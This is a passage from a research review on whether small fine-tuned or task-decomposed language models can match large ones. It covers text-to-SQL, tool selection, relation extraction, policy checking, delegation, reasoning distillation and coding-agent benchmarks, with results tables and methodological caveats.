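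The Arctic and Databricks results are evidence for specialisation. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (2026) explicitly avoids training on intermediate steps, and both models learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended mainly on whether the finished query returned the right result. Databricks trained Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on only BIRD's 9,428 training examples, which raised its score on the development set from 64.8% to 70.8%. The same model, also untrained, scored 54.9% in Beskorovainyi's tests, where the prompt listed bare table and column names. Much of the ten-point difference between the two untrained scores probably comes from how the teams presented the database, so a badly written prompt can lower accuracy by more than this training raised it.

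Spider has become less useful for telling systems apart. *LIMIT* (2026) lists two recent fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models at 86% to 87% on Spider's development set, barely above the 85.5% of DTS-SQL. The same two models score 64% to 65% on BIRD's development set, compared with 55.8% for DTS-SQL.

Many of BIRD's reference answers are wrong. Thinking Machines, an AI company, audited about 2,500 of the training examples and found errors in 61% of them. It also found errors in more than half of a small evaluation set. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (2026), Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues traced over two thirds of the apparent failures on Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark to flawed labels. A model fine-tuned on BIRD's data can learn the annotators' habits, including some bad ones, which may inflate its score on the original test.

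Thinking Machines corrected the examples by hand and used them to fine-tune Kimi-K2.6. On the corrected evaluation set, the model got 91.4% right with a single query, while GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s. But Kimi-K2.6 is itself a very large open model, so the result supports fine-tuning without showing that small models can match large ones. The company argues that developers should train knowledge of the task into the model instead of building pipelines with separate stages. Yet its own training kept a form of decomposition. The model lost reward unless it turned each piece of background information into an explicit requirement (for example, that "sodium-free" means exactly zero sodium) and checked its query against the list. This penalty, together with a stricter test of whether two queries are equivalent, raised accuracy from 88.6% to 91.4%.

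Large models are clearly ahead on some harder benchmarks, at least when the alternatives aren't fine-tuned. In *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), where queries can also call AI functions inside the database, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.3% and the best open model scored 58.1%. Knowledge of the particular database can matter more than model size or training. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.2% on Spider 2.0-Snow, another hard benchmark, when given hand-prepared descriptions of each database. Older systems that saw only the raw schemas scored 31% or less, though they used weaker models.

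### Choosing the right tools

AI agents face a problem much like schema linking when they have thousands of tools to choose from. A *tool* is software that the model can call, for example to book a flight. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026), Zhou, Magesh and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to pick tools in two steps. Given a request to book a flight to New York and find a hotel there, the model first splits it into two needs. A search program finds up to 15 candidate tools for each need, and the same model then picks one from each list.

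The researchers first fine-tuned the models on examples written by Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 402 billion parameters. They then used reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each sub-task. A plan earned more if the search ranked every necessary tool near the top and no step was superfluous, and a selection earned a point only if it was exactly right. The final test had 2,124 requests, and a model passed if it chose all the necessary tools and no others:

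| Model and method | Requests passed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, trained | 37.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | 40.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 41.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, prompted to use the same two steps | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, best of four prompting methods | 30.6% |

Maverick, released in April 2025, was a weak comparison for a paper from October 2026, and Zhou and colleagues tested none of the leading reasoning models. The scoring probably also favoured the small models, because they were trained on 21,361 requests from the same collection, with examples of which tools its creators consider necessary. On TaskBench, which covers other kinds of tools and was not used in training, Maverick's best score was 80.6%, compared with 72.8% for the best small models.

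The study shows that both sub-tasks need training. Accuracy fell when the researchers replaced the trained planner with Maverick or an untrained Qwen3 8B, and also when they took the top search result instead of having the model choose. But they didn't train a small model to choose tools without a plan, so the study has no equivalent of the one-stage baseline in DTS-SQL. The untrained Maverick did best with a method that didn't split up the request. The two-step design also assumes that each need calls for exactly one tool and that no step depends on the result of another, which many real requests would violate.

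*Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested specialisation alone in a smaller experiment. A fine-tuned model of 4 billion parameters answered a yes-or-no question about each candidate tool, and a separate agent then did the task. The agent succeeded on 93.2% of 118 tasks, compared with 96.6% when a prompted Qwen model chose the tools. That difference is about four tasks and could be chance. The small model was slower, taking 1.6 seconds to judge 30 candidates, while prompted models of 26 to 27 billion parameters answered in under a second.

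### Extracting relations and checking claims

Small models have some of their largest leads over large models in *relation extraction*, the task of finding statements such as "X was born in Y" in a text and labelling them from a fixed list. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) fine-tuned five models of 0.36 to 3 billion parameters and compared them with two large models that got a minimal prompt and no examples. Their main measure was F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the relations and rarely reports false ones. On general texts, GPT-5.4 averaged an F1 of 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 one of 0.66, while a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with only 0.5 billion parameters reached 0.83.

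This comparison tests specialisation without decomposition. Even RoBERTa, a much older kind of model that assigns labels and doesn't generate text, beat both large models after training. The task depends heavily on each dataset's conventions, such as whether living in a city counts as a different relation from being born there. The small models had learned these conventions from many examples, whereas the large ones had to guess them. Christou and Tsoumakas say the comparison doesn't show that small models are intrinsically stronger. A fairer test would give the large models the annotation guidelines and a few solved examples.

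On fiction and biography, the tuned models beat GPT-5.4 by an average of more than 25 points. Most of that lead came from a dataset labelled by GPT-4o. On the dataset labelled by people, the lead was about 8 points (0.92 against 0.83).

Many systems that check whether a source supports an AI-written answer split the answer into single facts and check each one. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, trained a checker with 770 million parameters that matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost. GPT-4 had produced much of the checker's training data by splitting claims into facts and writing passages in which a fact followed only from two sentences together. Deleting one of those sentences produced an example of an unsupported claim. As with Curie in the travel experiment, the decomposition was in the training data and not in the answer. The finished checker could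 judge whole sentences, and splitting them first helped little.

A follow-up by Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), *Verifying the Verifiers*, found less favourable results for small checkers. About 16% of the examples in its collection of benchmarks were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, enough to change the ranking of the models. Large models given a few examples in the prompt, a baseline that earlier studies had often left out, were among the best. Small checkers struggled most with claims that required complex reasoning, and extra training on synthetic multi-step examples improved their performance on those claims.

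### Should agents run mostly on small models?

Belcak and colleagues (2025), most of them at the chip company Nvidia, generalise from results like these in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. They argue that most of an agent's calls to a language model are for a few narrow, repetitive jobs, such as filling in the arguments of a tool call. In their view, small models are already good enough for many of these jobs and much cheaper to run. The jobs also require little conversational range, but the output must be in exactly the right format, which fine-tuning can teach. Belcak and colleagues recommend logging an agent's calls, grouping them into recurring tasks and training a small model for each group, while keeping large models for open-ended reasoning and conversation.

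The paper reviewed three open-source agents and estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the agents' model calls. It judged this from the kinds of calls involved and didn't test the estimates by replacing the models and measuring the results.

Belcak and colleagues discuss the objection that a larger model of the same generation will understand language better even on a narrow job. They reply that fine-tuning can make up the difference and that agents break hard problems into simple parts anyway. Results on relation extraction support the claim about fine-tuning. The claim about breaking problems into parts depends on a good plan, and in *PEAR* a weak planner limited the whole system however strong the executor was.

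Small models also lose part of their economic advantage when traffic is light. A provider that serves one large model to many customers can keep its hardware busy, while a company with its own small models may leave expensive chips idle. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) measured this effect on an Nvidia B300 running a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each token took 994 millijoules with one user and 347 with sixteen, although each of the sixteen users waited about three times as long per token. Both researchers work for a company designing a chip to fix this problem, but nobody has manufactured it yet.

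They also trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for jobs around a large model, including safety screening and tool use. The 4-billion-parameter version beat eight open models of similar size on a test of multi-turn tool use. This shows that specialisation helps among small models, but not that one of them could replace the large model in the same job.

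## Is the training needed, or does the decomposition do the work?

When a small model trained on sub-tasks matches a large one, the reason could be the training or the smaller questions. Researchers can find out by giving the same small model the same questions without fine-tuning it, but few do. Wu and colleagues did this in part, and found that training helped Vicuna much more with solving maths problems than with splitting them into smaller questions. In the travel experiment, untrained Curie did no better than guessing, even with a chain-of-thought prompt. Small models now follow instructions much better than Curie did, and three studies from October and November 2026 got good results from small or cheap models without changing any weights.

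### Letting ordinary code do some of the steps

*Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) tested nine models, ranging from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder to Claude Fable 5.1, on a 3D scene editor that takes requests in plain English. None of the models had been trained for this task. If a user typed "turn the chair 90 degrees", for example, the system would have to find the chair in the scene, choose the operation "rotate" and extract the value 90. Some of the 88 test items asked for several operations at once, and nine asked for a name for an unlabelled part.

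Each model first did the whole job itself. In a second round, ordinary code found the objects and chose the operation wherever the request was unambiguous, split up requests with several operations, and left the rest to the model:

| Step (number of test items) | Qwen 0.5B alone | Qwen 0.5B with code | Fable 5.1 alone | Fable 5.1 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the operation (22) | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
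| Finding the objects (22) | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Extracting values (22) | 68% | 86% | 95% | 91% |
| Several operations (13) | 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Naming a part (9) | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| All 88 items | 27% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

All nine models scored 86% (19 of 22 items) on choosing the operation, because the code was now making nearly all of those choices. This greatly helped the small model but lowered the score of the large one, Fable, which had chosen the right operation for all 22 items by itself. The code was better than Fable at finding objects, so Fable still gained one item overall. With a strong model, it would probably have been best to use the code only for finding objects.

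Much of the small model's trouble was with formatting. With the code's help, the number of its answers containing no readable operation fell from 51 to zero, and its average answer shrank from 1,385 tokens to 26. A simpler remedy for bad formatting is to force the model to write valid output. Gowda tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three Claude models and saw no improvement over the ordinary prompt, but the comparison omitted the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which might have benefited most.

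The study covers one system, which its author built, and most of the Claude scores come from single runs. The code can find the chair only because somebody has labelled it. Having a model name the parts would replace this manual labelling, but naming was the one step that still depended on model size, though that result rests on only nine items. Gowda did not fine-tune a model for comparison, so training might have worked as well.

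The approach would have suited the restaurant questions, because a program can look up two distances and compare them without mistakes. The model would only have had to work out what the customer wanted, which today's small models could almost certainly do without training.

### Narrow questions for a cheap model

Code can't judge whether a customer is repeating an earlier complaint in new words. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, combined code with narrow questions to a cheap model in order to check whether AI systems follow company policies. One policy requires a customer-service agent to bring in a human if the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, and not otherwise. An early version of the program for this policy asked the cheap model two questions:

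| Question | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Did the customer raise the same unresolved request at least three times? | The whole conversation |
| Does this reply connect the customer with a human? | Only the agent's last reply |

If both answers are "yes" or both are "no", the agent acted correctly, and a line of code can check that.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote these programs. It started with the whole policy as a single question. In each of up to eight rounds, it ran the current program on labelled examples with GPT-5.4 nano answering, studied the mistakes, and reworded or split the questions. It also invented new examples on which the current program was likely to fail. The search used 39 to 103 human-labelled examples per task. The decomposition was therefore learned from data, although GPT-5.4 nano's weights never changed.

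The other three tasks were to audit an automated reviewer of fitness messages, check a research agent's plan, and identify which tiles on a dashboard a user meant:

| Model and method | Fitness messages | Escalation to a human | Agent plans | Dashboard tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, whole task | 60% | 56% | 59% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, decomposed | 85% | 82% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3 30B, decomposed | 87% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
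| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, decomposed | 78% | 91% | 86% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning, whole task | 94% | 89% | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning, whole task | 96% | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| Cost of Gemini relative to a decomposed cheap model | 9 times | 46 times | 15 times | 47 times |

(The scores for tiles measure how far the chosen set overlaps with the correct one.)

On average, DeepSeek with the decomposition scored 86%, about the same as Gemini (86.5%) and a little below GPT-5.5 (88.5%). On the fitness messages, however, it trailed Gemini by 18 points and saved the least money. The cost ratios assume a price close to DeepSeek's, count only its input tokens, and leave out what Opus 4.8 cost during the search. The decomposed programs were also more consistent. When Mazza and Levi ran the tile task five times, 5% to 7% of the answers from DeepSeek and a larger Qwen model changed at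 least once, compared with 26% for Gemini and 37% for GPT-5.5.

Splitting a policy into smaller questions was not enough by itself. CheckEval, an older method, turns a policy into a checklist and scores an item by its share of "yes" answers. With GPT-5.4 nano, it got 58% on escalation and 54% on plans, about the same as asking the whole question at once. The programs did better, probably because their code could apply exceptions, count, and include only the relevant text with each question. Decomposition helped stronger models less. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, it was no better than a well-optimised single prompt on two of the four tasks, and on the fitness messages the search ended with one question.

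Mazza and Levi argue that small fine-tuned models lose accuracy when a policy combines many conditions. That may be true, but they didn't fine-tune a small model on these four tasks.

### A large model with a small assistant

A large model can also split up a task while working on it. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) uses a system built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A large model leads each task, and a small one does supporting work such as finding the relevant code or running tests. The lead model was GPT-6.1 Sol, and the assistant was either a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 or a 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM5, neither trained for the role. The lead model had a short instruction to delegate investigation and testing, write the code changes itself, and check any reported fact that its solution depended on.

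The researchers tried this with and without the instruction on 50 long programming tasks from a collection called DeepSWE. The costs are what Sol charged, relative to Sol working in the usual way:

| Who does the legwork | Solved, no instruction | Cost | Solved, with instruction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol itself | 29 | 100% | 34 | 60% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 28 | 55% | 29 | 33% |
| MiniCPM5 2B | 22 | 51% | 30 | 34% |

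Working alone on a sample of 30 tasks, the small models did poorly, with Qwen solving five and MiniCPM none. As assistants they were almost equally useful, as long as the large model did the difficult work itself. Without the instruction, the team lost seven tasks by using the 2-billion-parameter assistant. Well over half of the saving came from the instruction, which also made Sol much cheaper when it did the routine work itself.

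Sol answered 663 of 694 search questions correctly both with and without the Qwen assistant, but using the assistant cut the cost to 41%. The programming figures leave out the cost of running Qwen, but including it at market prices would raise the total on DeepSWE only to 38%. Delegation increased the median time for a DeepSWE task from 25 to 38 minutes. The saving also depends on how the lead model works. Claude Opus 5.5 plans more and does less of the routine work, so its cost fell only to 69%.

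The small models needed no training here because the large model chose what to give them and read every report. This setup lowers the cost of using a large model but still requires one.

### When extra calls make things worse

Prajapati and Mohite (2026), in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, split the work among five roles, all played by an untrained Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. One role restated the problem, and the others planned, solved, checked and gave the final answer. The roles first exchanged their results as JSON, a structured data format, and then in plain text. The researchers compared this with a single call and with *self-revision*, in which the model answers and then checks its answer in a second call. They used GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems:

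| Method | GSM8K | Tokens per GSM8K problem | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 75.0% | 295 | 96.3% |
| Five roles, JSON | 45.0% | 8,688 | 56.0% |
| Five roles, plain text | 82.0% | 3,098 | 81.7% |
| Self-revision | 86.2% | 416 | 66.5% |

The model often wrote broken JSON, so later roles had to work with the fragments. Switching to plain text fixed most of this, but self-revision still did better on maths and used about a seventh of the tokens.

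Little of self-revision's gain came from the second call. The first call alone scored 85.4%, ten points more than the ordinary single call, presumably because the prompts differed. On HumanEval, the second call repaired four programs but broke 51 working ones, because its prompt required a full program every time. Without that requirement, the score was 96.3%. A single call with a good prompt therefore beat the five roles on both tests.

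In this pipeline, unlike the decompositions by Gowda and by Mazza and Levi, most roles still had to understand the whole problem, so the system made more calls without making the questions much smaller. Every call is also another chance to fail, as *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) points out. That paper splits a task into single steps, but relies on correcting errors at each one to keep the chain intact. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors cluster on a few hard steps, and that a model that sees only one step at a time can't recover from them. OpenAI's o4-mini could solve a checkers puzzle only up to size 11 with strict splitting, but up to size 13 when it could look ahead.

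*Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to compare prompting methods that do everything in one call with methods that plan first and then make a call for each part. The multi-call version that could work on independent parts in parallel used about four times as many tokens as the single-call methods, and on one task a simpler version used ten times as many. On GSM8K, the best multi-call method scored 92.5%, slightly below ordinary chain of thought at 93.5%. Multiple calls did help when the model had to write a story that included the answers to five trivia questions, raising the score from 50% to 64%. Those questions are independent, whereas the steps of a maths problem follow one line of reasoning that fits easily into a single answer.

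### What training adds

Splitting a task doesn't help if the solver can't do one of the parts. In one of Zenkner and colleagues' list puzzles, a decomposer trained only to copy the reference lists started from [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] and predicted [7, 0, 2, 3, -1] as the next list. Three of the five numbers were right, but no single operation could have produced that list, because the operation would have had to turn the two 1s into different numbers. After the decomposer was also trained against the solver, it predicted a list that the solver could reach, and the solver went on to complete the task.

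*Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) tested how much pipelines of several model calls improve programming by general-purpose models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 46.7% of HumanEval alone and 57.3% when it could run its code and repair the errors. An automated search through more elaborate pipelines reached 59.9%, which was not a significant improvement. A Qwen model of the same size, trained on code, scored 81.5% in a single attempt. But it led by only two points on a second set of programming problems, and the two models come from different developers, so training may not explain the whole gap. Training on code in general is also a much larger undertaking than fine-tuning on a few sub-tasks.

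Small models may need training to split a task. When Liu and colleagues asked untrained Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters for a plan, the models often got the required format wrong. Versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1 made fewer such mistakes at these sizes but more at 14 billion parameters. In the tool-selection study by Zhou and colleagues, accuracy also fell when an untrained model did the planning instead.

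If the untrained model already does every part well, the remaining reason to train is to get the whole answer in one call. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used decomposition to produce the training data for this in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. In one experiment, a very small model found routes through single rooms, a program joined them into longer routes, and the model was then trained to give the whole route at once. After twelve rounds of this, a model that had started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms got 80.9% of routes through two to thirteen rooms right. One that had started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%, because its mistakes on single rooms became part of its training data. The untrained model is therefore worth testing on each sub-task before it is trained on the whole task.

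## Does step-by-step reasoning still need a large model?

Step-by-step reasoning no longer needs a large model when problems are short and their answers are easy to check, as in competition maths. In 2022 Wei and colleagues put the threshold for such reasoning at around 100 billion parameters. In June 2026 a model with 3 billion parameters matched one with 671 billion on a well-known maths competition. A large model can still be needed to discover the steps that a small model learns, to carry out long tasks without going wrong, and to supply facts. Discovering the steps happens mostly during training, so the people who use the small model may never have to run the large one.

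### Training small models on written solutions

In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun asked the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to solve training questions step by step, and kept each solution that ended in the right answer. They then fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters on those solutions. The largest student was Curie, the small model in the travel experiment. These are its scores on five of the 12 tasks:

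| Task | Curie, asked for steps | Trained on answers only | Trained on solutions | Trained on several solutions per question | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (simple sums in words) | 5.0% | 15.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% | 78.9% |
| GSM8K | 2.4% | 6.1% | 6.8% | | 40.3% |
| Working out dates | 15.3% | 14.4% | 60.4% | 83.8% | 73.9% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 31.1% | 33.8% | 64.4% | 73.3% | 50.2% |
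| CommonSenseQA | 20.0% | 76.2% | 56.8% | | 61.8% |

Curie did best on puzzles with a few simple rules, and on two of them it beat its teacher. Curie had an advantage because it was trained on each task and the teacher was not. Many test questions also followed the same templates as training questions, although the student models kept some of their ability when Ho and colleagues used different templates for training and testing.

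On GSM8K, training on solutions was less than one point better than training on answers. On CommonSenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, it was 19 points worse, perhaps because those questions depend more on a single piece of knowledge than on a series of steps. Ho and colleagues suggest that small models can learn to reason within a limited domain, but that this may not work for tasks that need broad knowledge.

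Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, concentrated on maths. Their teacher, a version of GPT-3.5, wrote 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 GSM8K questions, and they trained four sizes of Google's FlanT5 on the correct ones. To see what happened to the models' general ability, they also used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 26 varied reasoning tasks. The table gives scores before and after training:

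| FlanT5 size | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard, with steps | BIG-Bench Hard, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0% → 13.4% | 25.9% → 0.1% | 24.2% → 3.1% |
| 760 million | 6.9% → 20.2% | 30.9% → 0.3% | 30.3% → 6.5% |
| 3 billion | 13.5% → 22.4% | 35.8% → 0.0% | 39.9% → 3.2% |
| 11 billion | 16.1% → 27.1% | 41.8% → 0.0% | 47.4% → 19.6% |

The trained models' accuracy in maths rose steadily with size, with no threshold below which training was useless. The largest student came close to the 29.9% that PaLM reached with about 62 billion parameters, but stayed far below its teacher's 63.1%.

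The models lost general ability as they improved at maths. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the BIG-Bench Hard score with written steps fell to zero within the first 10,000 training examples, before most of the gain in maths. Zero is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions, so the models had probably stopped answering in the expected form. The drop shown in the table may therefore be larger than their actual loss of reasoning ability.

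A small model can also learn from a larger one how to look things up. In *FireAct*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 answer HotpotQA questions, which require several facts, by alternating written thoughts with Google searches. They then fine-tuned other models on 500 successful attempts. The score of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 21.2% to 34.4%, above the 31.4% that GPT-3.5 reached with the best of the prompts they tried, but GPT-4 scored 45.0% with an ordinary chain of thought.

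Fine-tuning also made the models less sensitive to bad searches. When the search tool returned nothing half the time, prompted GPT-3.5 fell from 31.4% to 20.8%, while fine-tuned GPT-3.5 fell from 39.2% to 33.6%.

### Small reasoning models since 2025

In 2025 DeepSeek distilled its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model into smaller open models (*DeepSeek-R1*). The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists their scores. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 83.9% of MATH-500 and 28.9% of the 2024 AIME problems. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 92.8% and 55.5%, and the 32-billion-parameter model solved 94.3% and 72.6%. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters therefore added only 1.5 percentage points on MATH-500, but 17.1 on the harder AIME.

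Models have also improved quickly without growing much larger. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, solved 20.8% of AIME 2026 problems, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 solved 89.2%, according to company figures quoted in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026). Gemma 3 answered without a thinking mode, so much of the gain probably comes from training Gemma 4 to reason.

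One of the strongest small models for maths and programming comes from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, compare it with other models on AIME, on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3% | 80.2% | 70.2% |
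| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0% | 62.0% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 12 billion | 77.5% | 72.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 90.2% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not published | 95.1% | 84.8% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not published | 91.7% | 87.4% | 91.9% |

The other models' scores come from their developers and from public leaderboards, so the test conditions may differ. AIME no longer separates strong models well, because most of them solve nearly every problem. On OJBench, a harder set of programming problems, VibeThinker scored 38.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 58.8%. The large models in the table are also no longer the leading ones.

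Still, the result doesn't seem to come from memorised test questions. On LeetCode programming contests held in April and May 2026, shortly before the model's release, 123 of its 128 first attempts passed every test, compared with 127 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6.

VibeThinker also avoided the collapse that Fu and colleagues saw in their student models. It scored 93.4% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, probably because its training included general conversation and ended with reinforcement learning on instructions.

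Other developers aim for models that are useful on a phone or a robot. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), from Nvidia, describes a small Gemma 4 model trained further for conversation and tool use. In November 2026, the new model had a higher average score on 21 benchmarks than the original Gemma model or Qwen3.5-4B, and it wrote fewer tokens.

### Who discovers the steps?

Both VibeThinker and the distilled DeepSeek models started with solutions written by stronger models. To see how much those solutions contributed, one can compare models that learned only from their own attempts with models that had a teacher. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists enough results on AIME 2024 to do this for models built on Qwen 2.5:

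| Size | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Distilled, then reinforcement learning (best result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| 7 billion | 37% to 43% | 55.5% | 69.8% |
| 32 billion | 47% to 48% | 72.6% | 79.7% |

At 7 billion parameters, a model distilled from a teacher scored at least 12 points higher on AIME than one trained with reinforcement learning alone, and it gained another 14 points from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. These figures come from different teams, and AIME has only 30 problems a year. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) retested the distilled model before and after the extra reinforcement learning and reported scores of 46.5% and 63.5%. Both are lower than the original scores, but the 17-point gap is similar.

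Reinforcement learning depends on occasional success. In DeepSeek's method, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and it learns nothing from a problem if all of them fail. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance of this is

> (1 − p)¹⁶

At p = 1% the chance is about 85%, and at p = 20% it is about 3%. A teacher's solutions can therefore turn problems a small model almost never solves into ones it can practise on. Xu and colleagues give most weight to problems the model solves about half the time.

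A larger model succeeds more often from the start, so it can discover more by itself. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had no worked solutions to imitate, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 during reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained in a similar way reached 47.0%. The two starting models differed in more than size, but the result suggests that a large model is better at discovering steps, even if a small one can later follow them.

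Reinforcement learning on more problems doesn't easily replace training on a stronger model's solutions. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model scored 61.2% on AIME 2024 after training on only 920 solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Three models of the same size, trained only with reinforcement learning on 8,000 to 57,000 problems, scored 27.3% to 50.6%. The 920 problems came from earlier AIME competitions, so they were unusually good preparation for the test.

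Small models can still learn a lot from their own attempts. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* reports that reinforcement learning on maths raised Qwen3-4B from 16.3% to 62.5% on AIME 2026, and Qwen3-1.7B from 9.2% to 29.6% after a shorter run. But their developer had already trained these models, possibly on solutions from larger models, so the results don't show what a small model could do without a teacher.

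VibeThinker's training combined the two sources. Stronger models first wrote several solutions to each problem, and the small model was trained on those that passed a check. Xu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train it on maths, programming and science. They collected correct solutions the model had produced during this stage and trained it on those as well, before a final round on following instructions.

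### Can a chain of thought be too hard to learn from?

A strong teacher is not always the best one. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 maths problems. One set of solutions came from an ordinary model and was short. The other came from a reasoning model of the same size, 32 billion parameters, and contained long chains with second thoughts and corrections. The average scores on five maths tests for the Qwen 2.5 students were:

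| Student | Trained on short solutions | Trained on long chains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 |

Training on long reasoning chains hurt students with up to 3 billion parameters and helped larger ones, a pattern Li and colleagues call the *learnability gap*. Four Llama models showed the same pattern. The gap was smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already specialised in maths, so they suspect small students lack the background knowledge to follow a long argument. A mix of one long chain to every four short solutions worked better than either alone, and raised the 3-billion-parameter student's average score to 45.9.

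But the gap can't come from a fixed limit on what a 3-billion-parameter model can learn. VibeThinker started from a Qwen 2.5 coding model of that size, and Xu and colleagues dropped every chain shorter than 5,000 tokens in the second phase of its training. The trained model solved more than 90% of recent AIME problems, whereas Li and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter student solved 3.3% of an earlier AIME after training on long chains.

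The amount and order of training probably explain much of this. Xu and colleagues trained VibeThinker first on a broad mixture of tasks and then on the hardest problems. Their curriculum resembles the one in compositional fine-tuning, but it sorts examples by difficulty instead of by sub-task.

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) also suggests that the amount of data matters. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a small set of long chains scored 42.6% on maths problems, compared with 81.8% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, which was trained on far more. At 32 billion parameters the difference was only four points. The amount of data does not fully explain the gap between the small models, because DeepSeek's started from a model already specialised in maths. For a company with a few thousand examples and a general-purpose small model, short solutions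 or a mixture are the safer choice.

### Carrying out long tasks

Competition problems have short statements and a single final answer. Fixing a fault in a large program takes many more actions, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, tested 36 open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They looked closely at GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 30 billion parameters, and GLM-4.7, which has 355 billion. The difficulty is an estimate of how long an experienced engineer would need:

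| Difficulty | Number of issues | Solved by the 30-billion model | Solved by the 355-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (under 15 minutes) | 194 | 62% | 77% |
| Medium (15 minutes to an hour) | 261 | 36% | 68% |
| Hard (over an hour) | 45 | 2% | 36% |

On the hard issues, the small model solved one and the large model 16. Accumulated mistakes don't seem to explain the whole gap. If solving a hard issue were like solving four easy ones in a row, the large model would solve about 35% (0.77⁴), which is close to its actual score, and the small model would solve about 15% (0.62⁴), or roughly seven issues instead of one. This crude calculation suggests that some hard issues need a step that the small model can't do at all.

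The evidence is limited because each model tried each issue only once and few of the issues were hard. The table also probably overstates how much size matters, because GLM-4.7-Flash was not the best model of its size. It solved about 43% of all issues, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with 35 billion parameters, solved 61.2%. Zhou and colleagues chose GLM-4.7-Flash because it was cheaper to run. They leave open whether an agent could split the harder issues into easier sub-tasks for the small model.

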